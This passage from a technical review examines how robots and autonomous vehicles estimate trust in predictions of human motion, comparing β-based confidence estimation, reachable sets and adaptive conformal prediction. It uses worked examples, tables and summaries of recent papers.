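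The robot has some safety margin because it assumes that the driver might hold the most extreme allowed control for the full three seconds. If the standard deviation of the acceleration is 1 m/s², holding that control moves the car 0.4 m from its predicted position at β = 1 and 2.4 m at β = 0.03. Nakamura and Bansal chose γ to make the regions resemble those that Trajectron++ produces by random sampling. A driver who brakes or steers more sharply than the range allows can still leave the region.

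The robot uses this range to find the forward reachable set, which here is every place the other car could be during the next three seconds. Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation again whenever β changes would take too long, so Nakamura and Bansal solve it once in advance for all ranges. They do this by treating the limits of the range as extra, constant parts of the car's state.

The enlarged problem has 14 dimensions. Four are the car's position, heading and speed, one is its starting speed, and eight are the upper and lower limits on both controls at the start and end of the forecast. The last is presumably time. Grid methods cannot handle a problem of this size, so the method used is DeepReach, which trains a neural network to approximate the value function V. Training needs no solved examples, because it picks random states and penalises the network wherever its output violates the equation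 or the known starting condition. Once the network is trained, checking for a collision takes 0.0037 seconds on average. The same network works for any β that keeps the control limits within the range used in training.

*Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) introduced this technique. In one of its simulations, a vehicle fleeing a pursuer temporarily lost half its ability to turn. The vehicle narrowly escaped when it switched to the reachable set for its reduced turning ability, but collided when it kept using the original set.

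The tradeoff for this speed is that V is only approximate, so the "safety assurances" that Nakamura and Bansal update are estimates. Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, warn that incomplete training can cause a learned set to label unsafe states near its boundary as safe. They also point out that earlier methods for adapting reachable sets during operation give no probabilistic guarantee for the final set.

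### A U-turn and a missed stop sign

Nakamura and Bansal tested the method on two scenes from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded traffic scenes. In both, the robot car approaches an intersection at 21 m/s. In the first, a driver stopped in the rightmost lane makes a U-turn across the robot's path, while Trajectron++ predicts that the driver will stay put or move slowly. In the second, a driver ignores a stop sign, while Trajectron++ predicts that the driver will remain stopped because the surrounding cars do.

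The robot brakes when its path crosses the other car's reachable set, and it cannot steer out of the way. It slows down gently if it can stop before the line, and otherwise brakes at 10 m/s². At that rate it needs

21² / (2 × 10) ≈ 22 m

to stop. Without the confidence estimate, it notices the danger too late to stop before the line:

| Case | Warning before the line, with confidence | Without confidence | Where the robot stops without confidence |
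|---|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 52.5 m | 10.5 m | 11.6 m past the line |
| Stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.8 m | 16.2 m past the line |

The last column follows from the stopping distance and does not include the collisions, which happened in both cases. With the confidence estimate, the robot brakes at 4.2 and 4.6 m/s² and stops before the line.

A caption in the paper gives the distance to the stop sign as 37.3 m instead of 47.8 m. The larger figure fits the reported braking, since a robot decelerating from 21 m/s at 4.61 m/s² stops in 47.8 m. Stopping within 37.3 m would require 5.9 m/s². The robot covers the difference of about 10.5 m in the half second between recorded frames, so the caption may describe the next frame. The robot could have stopped before the line in either case.

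With the confidence estimate, the warning comes four frames, or two seconds, earlier in both scenes. A warning one second later would still have left time for full braking, so the result does not depend on the exact frame.

The evidence is still limited. Nakamura and Bansal picked the two scenes because such manoeuvres are rare in the data and they expected the predictor to fail. They also tuned β_low by hand until the robot behaved safely in both scenes without being too cautious. They do not report how often the same settings would make the robot brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic, and frequent hard braking endangers those behind. A robot with β fixed at 0.03 would have been a useful comparison, as it might have avoided both collisions without estimating anything.

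The other driver also does not react to the robot. A real driver might wait if a car were approaching at 76 km/h, or speed up if it slowed down. Nakamura and Bansal leave such interactions to future work.

### How quickly trust returns

When Nakamura and Bansal varied β_low in the U-turn scene, confidence fell equally fast in every case but recovered later when β_low was higher. An observation shifts the belief only if the two values of β predict different things. When β_low is very low, its bell curve is wide and gives little probability to any particular control, so a driver who behaves roughly as predicted is strong evidence against it. Raising β_low towards 1 narrows its curve and makes the two curves more alike, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence.

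Suppose the belief in β = 1 has fallen to 1%, and the driver's steering and acceleration are then each one standard deviation from the forecast at every step. Without smoothing, confidence returns as follows:

| β_low | Each step multiplies the odds of β = 1 by | Steps until β = 1 is the likelier value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 12.6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 10 |

With half-second steps, recovery takes one second in the first case and five seconds in the last. After a large error, however, confidence falls about equally fast for all three values. If the controls are six standard deviations from the forecast, a single observation lowers the belief in β = 1 from 50% to almost zero.

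β_low therefore controls both how far the forecast can widen and how long it stays wide, and a designer cannot lengthen the caution without also weakening it. Adjusting the smoothing would help separate the two.

### Confidence on the highway

*Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), from Delft University of Technology and partner institutions, presents a similar method. The robot first checks whether the two cars are inside a worst-case backward reachable tube computed in advance. If they are outside it, the robot needs no forecast. If they are inside, a neural network predicts whether the driver will change lanes and how the car will accelerate, and the robot calculates the probability of a collision over the next two seconds. This order limits the effect of false alarms, because a fall in confidence changes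 nothing while even the worst case is safe.

Their coefficient multiplies the standard deviations, so a high value means low trust, the opposite of β elsewhere. The robot considers factors of 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 and 3, and averages the forecasts, weighted by its belief in each factor. These factors correspond to values from β = 9 to β = 0.11 in Nakamura and Bansal's formula, so the robot can assume less uncertainty than the network predicts.

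In Wang and colleagues' examples, the belief settled on 1/3, the factor that gave the narrowest forecast. On recorded German highway traffic, using the five factors raised the accuracy of position forecasts two seconds ahead from 30% to 39% during lane changes, and from 45% to 53% when cars kept their lane. Most of this gain probably came from correcting a network whose forecasts were too wide. A fixed factor of 1/3 might have done just as well, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

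The narrower forecasts also made it easier to distinguish a crash from a near miss in simulation. When a slower car cut in and caused a crash at 5.0 seconds, the estimated collision probability at 2.4 seconds was about 20% with the confidence estimate and 10% without it. When the car cut in slightly faster and there was no crash, the collision probability peaked at 3% with the confidence estimate and 16% without it. However, the simulated drivers followed smooth, standard paths, so these tests provide little evidence about drivers whose behavior the network predicts poorly.

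### Newer ways to monitor a predictor

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) presents a monitor for detecting lasting changes in a predictor's errors, such as those that snow might cause. The monitor compares blocks of 50 errors with the pattern from normal driving, adds up the discrepancies, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In tests on recorded paths with artificial shifts averaging half a metre, it detected the changes 15 to 35% sooner than earlier methods with a similar rate of false alarms. But when set to catch 95% of the changes, it also flagged 24 to 39% of normal cases, depending on the dataset. At ten measurements a second, a block takes five seconds to fill, which is far too long for the U-turn.

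They also found that errors in normal traffic alternate between a low and a high level. The estimated probability of switching was 0.15 for cars following one another on a highway, but 0.91 in areas crowded with pedestrians. If these are probabilities per step, a bad forecast among pedestrians is usually followed by a good one. This undermines the assumption that a model that has just fitted badly will keep fitting badly.

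A monitor could instead read the network's internal activity. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared the two approaches on one network that draws road maps and another that plans routes. Each monitor's score was the chance that it would rate a random failure as riskier than a random success. For the planner, a monitor that read internal activity scored 0.868, while one that used only the car's state, its driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. The result favours simple methods like β, which also need only the network's output, although neither network predicted what other drivers would do.

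A bad prediction does not always make the robot drive worse. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, ranked 96 simulated driving scenes by prediction error and by regret, a measure of how much better the robot could have acted in hindsight. The worst 20 or so scenes on each measure overlapped by only 35%. In one scene, the predictor kept predicting that a distant car would change lanes, which did not affect the robot. Nakamura and colleagues criticise confidence estimates based on Bayes' rule for judging the predictor in isolation. This criticism applies less to the two nuScenes cases, because a wider forecast makes the robot brake only if the forecast reaches the robot's path.

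Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, estimate confidence for simulated drivers who react to the robot. Their planner adjusts a neural forecast for how each driver might respond. It then tracks whether the adjusted or the original forecast better explains the driver's movements, and makes smaller adjustments when the original does better. The confidence estimate improved the score for time to collision, most clearly in lane changes, but had no consistent effect on the other scores. Because it only compares the two forecasts, it cannot detect when both are wrong.

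Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, do without a neural predictor. Their robot starts with a deliberately small set of controls for each driver and enlarges it whenever the driver does something outside it. They tested it in 33 runs based on one recorded cut-in:

| Controls the robot guards against | Collisions | Average speed |
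|---|---|---|
| None beyond a single predicted path | 27% | 19.9 m/s |
| Set learned from the driver | 0% | 19.3 m/s |
| Fixed worst-case set | 0% | 15.8 m/s |

With the learned set, the robot was almost as fast as when it ignored the uncertainty, and it had no more collisions than when it assumed the worst case, but the test covered only 33 variations of one event. The set also never shrinks, so a single swerve makes the robot more cautious around that driver for the rest of the encounter.

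## Calibrating forecasts on past errors

A robot can be 95% sure of a value of β and still mispredict the person's position much more than 5% of the time. The 95% measures how well that β explains the person's last few steps compared with the other values on the robot's list. Coverage, the share of cases in which the person's real position falls inside the predicted region, depends on how well the whole model describes people. For example, the robot may rightly settle on a low β for someone who walks steadily away from the only listed goal. But after nine steps, as in the earlier example, the person is far outside the region that holds 95% of the forecast's probability, so that region has zero coverage for people who walk this way.

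Conformal prediction uses the errors of earlier forecasts to set the size of the prediction region. It works with any predictor and doesn't require a model of why people move as they do.

### Choosing a radius

Suppose a designer has recorded nine people and found that the predictor's two-second forecasts were off by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4 m. If n is the number of past errors and α is the share of misses the designer accepts, the region is a circle around the predicted position with

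radius = the k-th smallest past error, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For 80% coverage, k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the radius is 1.0 m. This gives 80% coverage because, if the tenth person is no different from the first nine, their error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, and eight of those places are inside the circle. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference.

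Higher coverage requires more data. With nine errors, 95% coverage would need the tenth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the region has to be infinite. The designer needs at least 19 errors for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%, the level that matches the quadcopter's 1% threshold.

The 80% is also an average over everyone the robot meets. If four in five people walk to listed goals, the circle could contain all of them and miss everyone else. The guarantee would still hold, even though the robot would always be wrong about the people its model does not describe.

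### Letting misses enlarge the region

Errors from a single walk are not exchangeable, because consecutive errors resemble each other and the pattern changes when the person does something new. Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, corrects the region as errors arrive. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, brought it into motion planning. The robot replaces α in the formula for k with a working value α(t), which it updates after every observation:

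α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here err(t) is 1 if the person was outside the region and 0 otherwise, and γ is a learning rate. Suppose α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, and the three largest of 19 past errors are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 m. If the list of errors stays the same, two misses followed by a run of hits have this effect:

| Observations so far | α(t) | k | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 18 | 1.0 m |
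| 1 miss | 0.055 | 19 | 1.5 m |
| 2 misses | 0.010 | 20 | No limit |
| 2 misses, 1 hit | 0.015 | 20 | No limit |
| 2 misses, 8 hits | 0.050 | 19 | 1.5 m |
| 2 misses, 18 hits | 0.100 | 18 | 1.0 m |

Each miss lowers α(t) by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits offset one miss. This ratio keeps the long-run share of misses near one in ten.

When k exceeds the number of past errors, Dixit and colleagues set the radius to the largest physically possible error. For a walking person, a circle of that radius contains the whole forward reachable set. Repeated misses therefore return the robot to planning for the worst case, whereas a falling β widens the forecast only to that of a random walk.

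The list of errors also changes, and this can affect the radius more than the rule does. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) works through an example with the last 30 errors, a 5% target and γ = 0.0008. The radius is 0.736 grid units, although the latest error was 0.068. With these settings k is 30, so the radius is the largest error in the list. It would take 23 misses in a row for the rule to change k. But any miss is a new largest error, so the radius immediately rises to that size and stays there until the error drops off the list.

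A designer therefore has to choose both the learning rate γ and the length of the list. Dixit and colleagues run ten learning rates in parallel, from 0.0008 to 0.13, and give more weight to those that have recently worked best, so that they don't rely on a single γ.

### What the average guarantees

Dixit and colleagues show that over T observations, the average probability that the region contains the person is at least

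1 − α − (α(0) + γ)/(Tγ),

where α(0) is the starting value. With α = α(0) = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, this guarantees 87% after 100 observations. With γ = 0.0008, the last term is still greater than 1, so the formula guarantees nothing, and reaching 87% takes about 4,200 observations. Few encounters with a pedestrian last that long.

Because the guarantee is an average over time, all ten misses in 100 observations could come just after the person turns towards the robot. A rule that ignored the person and made the region infinite nine times out of ten and empty the tenth would also achieve 90% coverage. The proof also applies only to forecasts one step ahead. Dixit and colleagues use the same rule for longer forecasts because past errors are a good guide to future ones, but they do not prove that it achieves the target coverage.

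The regions can also be too large. Dixit and colleagues tested the rule on a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and set a target miss rate of 10%. The one-step regions for the positions of its two weights missed only 0.9 to 2.4% of the time.

Dixit and colleagues mainly tested their method on a simulated drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 runs per setting. At a 2.5% target, the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of the runs in which its planner kept finding a path. On average, it passed the frisbee at about half the distance of a drone that assumed bell-shaped errors, so it wasted less space. But its planner found a path throughout in only 83.8% of runs, compared with 97.1% for the other drone. They attribute this to sudden changes in the size of the regions when γ is too large. Their safety proof assumes that the planner always finds a path, so it does not apply to the other 16%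 of runs.

### Calibration compared with β

The adaptive rule is slower than β to react when a person turns. The robot can't score a two-second forecast until two seconds have passed, so it uses the error of the forecast it made two seconds ago. Suppose the predictor extends a person's current velocity, and someone walking at 1 m/s turns 90 degrees. A forecast made just before the turn is off by 0.7 m after half a second and by 2.8 m after two seconds. By then the new forecasts are accurate again, because the person is walking straight in the new direction. The two-second region is therefore small at the turn and largest when the robot no longer needs the extra room. The one-step region reacts sooner, but this doesn't widen the longer-range regions, because each forecast length has its own list of errors. A single sidestep can lower β sharply, which widens the forecast for every future moment.

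Calibration works better when the model keeps making errors. If the robot predicts from a list of goals and the person walks steadily to a door that isn't on it, the errors remain large and the predicted region grows until it contains the person. Calibration also works well for someone pacing during a phone call, because the record of past errors still includes the large ones from the last few turns. But β recovers between turns and is highest just before the next one.

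A weakness of the usual conformal methods is that they draw a circle around one predicted position, and the circle has to be large enough to reach every place the person might plausibly go. If someone may be heading for either of two doors, the circle also covers the floor between them, while a forecast based on β can split into two branches.

The two methods also fail for different reasons. Estimating β requires a designer to list goals and write down an action value, and doesn't guarantee coverage if these are wrong. Calibration needs past errors, which the robot doesn't have for someone who has just come into view.

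### Crowds with people in a hurry

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* describes a robot that learned by trial and error to cross a simulated 12 m square among 20 people. The robot draws a circle around each person's predicted position and adjusts its radius directly, without keeping a list of errors. With a target miss rate of 10% and a learning rate of 0.1, each miss adds 9 cm to the radius and each hit removes 1 cm. For every person and forecast length, the robot runs three of these updates in parallel, each with a different learning rate. During training, a constraint limits how far the robot may intrude into the circles.

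The researchers then let a fifth of the people walk at up to 2 m/s, faster than anyone had walked in training. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal:

| Method | Usual crowd | Some people rushing | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles and constraint, neural predictor | 96.9% | 87.2% | 9.8 |
| Circles and constraint, constant velocity | 96.0% | 87.1% | 9.0 |
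| Circles without the constraint | 94.1% | 77.0% | 17.1 |
| Neither circles nor constraint | 92.7% | 74.2% | 18.5 |
| CrowdNav++ (learned) | 86.1% | 73.2% | 12.9 |
| SafeCrowdNav (learned) | 89.1% | 69.7% | 19.4 |
| ORCA (fixed rules) | 67.8% | 60.3% | 7.5 |
| Model predictive control | 73.8% | 49.8% | 24.0 |

With both circles and constraint, success fell by 9 to 10 points, compared with 13 to 19 for the other learned methods. ORCA's success fell less, but from a much lower level. Most of the improvement came from the constraint that made the robot keep out of the circles, and giving it the circles alone helped very little. The choice of predictor hardly mattered, so a robot that extends people's current velocity can do as well as one with a neural network if it keeps track of its prediction errors.

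The extra safety slowed the robot with the neural predictor, which took 17.5 seconds to reach its goal in the usual crowd, compared with 12.9 seconds without circles or constraint. It still collided in about 13% of runs when some people were rushing. Measured coverage was 90 to 92%, close to the target, but the circles were too small when the robot began to track a person. In a trial with a real robot, the circles took about three seconds to shrink after a person who had been walking around it stood still.

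Calibrated forecasts also didn't protect the robot from a wrong assumption about cooperation. In tests with people who ignored the robot, the version trained among people who made way for it collided in 49.5% of runs, compared with 2.9% for the version trained among people who ignored it.

### When the regions become too large

In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that the radius of plain adaptive regions repeatedly jumped to infinity when people's behaviour changed. With eight people walking in random directions, a planner that had to avoid these regions reached its goal in two of ten simulated runs.

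CoCoNav uses a steadier update that responds to both the latest miss and the running total of excess misses. Its planner tries to avoid the regions, then checks the finished path against them. If the path fails the check, the robot tries prepared manoeuvres, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If those fail too, it brakes and records that it had no certified action. In the same comparison, CoCoNav reached its goal in all ten runs and took 29 seconds on average, compared with 59 for the planner with plain adaptive regions. It collided in two runs and the other planner in one, so the results suggest better progress but not fewer collisions.

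In the main tests, with 4 to 12 people and three patterns of movement, CoCoNav succeeded in 80 to 100% of runs and collided in at most 10%. Each setting had only ten runs, too few to rule out a much higher collision rate. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot but report no safety measurements.

The proven limit on how often the robot comes too close to someone in the long run is the target miss rate, plus the share of steps in which the robot lost track of a person or had no certified action, plus a term that shrinks very slowly with time. If the constant that controls this last term is 1, the term adds 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps and still adds 11 after a million. A smaller constant tightens the limit but makes the region become infinite sooner.

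CoCoNav also combines the forecast errors for all the people into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares, and uses the resulting radius for each person. If every error is 30 cm, the combined error is 60 cm for four people and just over 1 m for twelve. The regions therefore grow with the crowd, even if each forecast is no less accurate.

### Calibrating the predictor during training

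Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object that conformal prediction needs data that the designer could have used for training, and that it resizes a badly shaped region without correcting its shape. They instead train the network to give reliable regions. If a two-dimensional bell curve is right, 39% of real positions fall within one standard deviation of its centre, 86% within two and 99% within three. Training penalises the network when the actual percentages differ from these.

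Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested four network designs on four sets of recorded pedestrians. Calibration reduced the average gap between predicted and actual coverage in 15 of the 16 combinations. They then placed a simulated robot among the recorded people. With calibrated forecasts, its success rate rose in ten combinations, fell in five and stayed the same in one. The largest improvement was from 71% to 85%, in a combination where the average coverage gap fell from 13 to 6 percentage points.

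Calibration was much worse in unfamiliar places. One network trained on three of the datasets and tested on the fourth had an average gap of 15 points, compared with 6 when training and test data came from the same place. A robot would still have to detect such a change while moving, either from its errors or by stretching the bell curve as Nakamura and Bansal do.

### Guarantees for a whole path

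Fisac and colleagues (2018) estimated a path's collision risk from the highest probability at any single moment, which can underestimate the risk of the whole path. In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) more cautiously add up the miss rates of the separate moments. Limiting the total to 5% over 20 moments requires 99.75% coverage at each moment, and so at least 399 past errors for each.

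*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) avoids adding up the miss rates by using a single score for each recorded path. It divides each error by the largest one seen in training for the same forecast, so that long forecasts do not dominate, and takes the worst result on the path as the score. Applying the conformal formula to these scores gives regions that hold for the whole path at once, and 95% coverage requires only 19 recorded paths.

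Stamouli and colleagues' method also ensures that the planner always has an acceptable path, provided it has one at the start. All the forecast regions hold at once with 95% probability, so the robot may rely on any forecast it has made so far, and an old plan stays acceptable even if the newest forecast widens. But this could be dangerous if the person behaves unlike anyone in the recordings, because the old forecast would still allow a path that the new one rules out. The researchers also assume that people do not react to the robot.

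Liang and colleagues handle changes in behaviour by comparing new errors with the recorded ones and switching to an adaptive rule if the errors differ. After the switch, the guarantee again holds only on average over time. They illustrate both planners with simulated examples but do not report success rates.

Similar methods exist for people working beside robot arms. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) produces regions 7.6 times smaller in volume than those from a standard that assumes people can move at 2 m/s in any direction. *CRISP* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal regions for collision warnings, which raised the share of dangerous cases detected from 47% to 68% but lowered the share of warnings that were correct from 82% to 65%.

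### Combining the two

No study seems to have directly compared conformal regions with forecasts that estimate β. Dixit and colleagues call the β-based methods heuristic, which fairly describes those methods' guarantees, but they did not test against them. The later studies described here do not report a system that combines the two approaches.

Combining β with calibration on past errors looks feasible, though. Thumm and colleagues divide each past error by the spread that their network predicted for that case, then apply the conformal formula to the ratios. A designer could do the same with the spread of a forecast based on β. Suppose 90% of past errors were at most 1.8 times the predicted spread, so the radius is set to 1.8 times the current spread. While the person walks directly to a listed goal and the spread is 0.3 m, the radius would be 0.54 m. If a sidestep changes β and widens the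 spread to 1 m, the radius would grow to 1.8 m immediately, rather than after a two-second forecast had failed.

To keep the branching shape as well, the designer could calibrate how much of the forecast's probability the region has to include. If people are inside the nominal 95% region only 80% of the time, the robot would use a region that includes more than 95%. This works poorly when someone walks steadily to an unlisted door, because that path is so improbable, even at low β, that the region might have to include almost all of the probability to cover it.

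Either version would need recordings of people whose goals are missing from the model. If every recorded person walked to a listed goal, the ratios would be too small for people who walk elsewhere. The designer could also keep separate lists of errors for moments of high and low confidence, so that accurate forecasts at high β don't mask frequent misses at low β. Each list would need enough data, and moments of low confidence are probably rarer.
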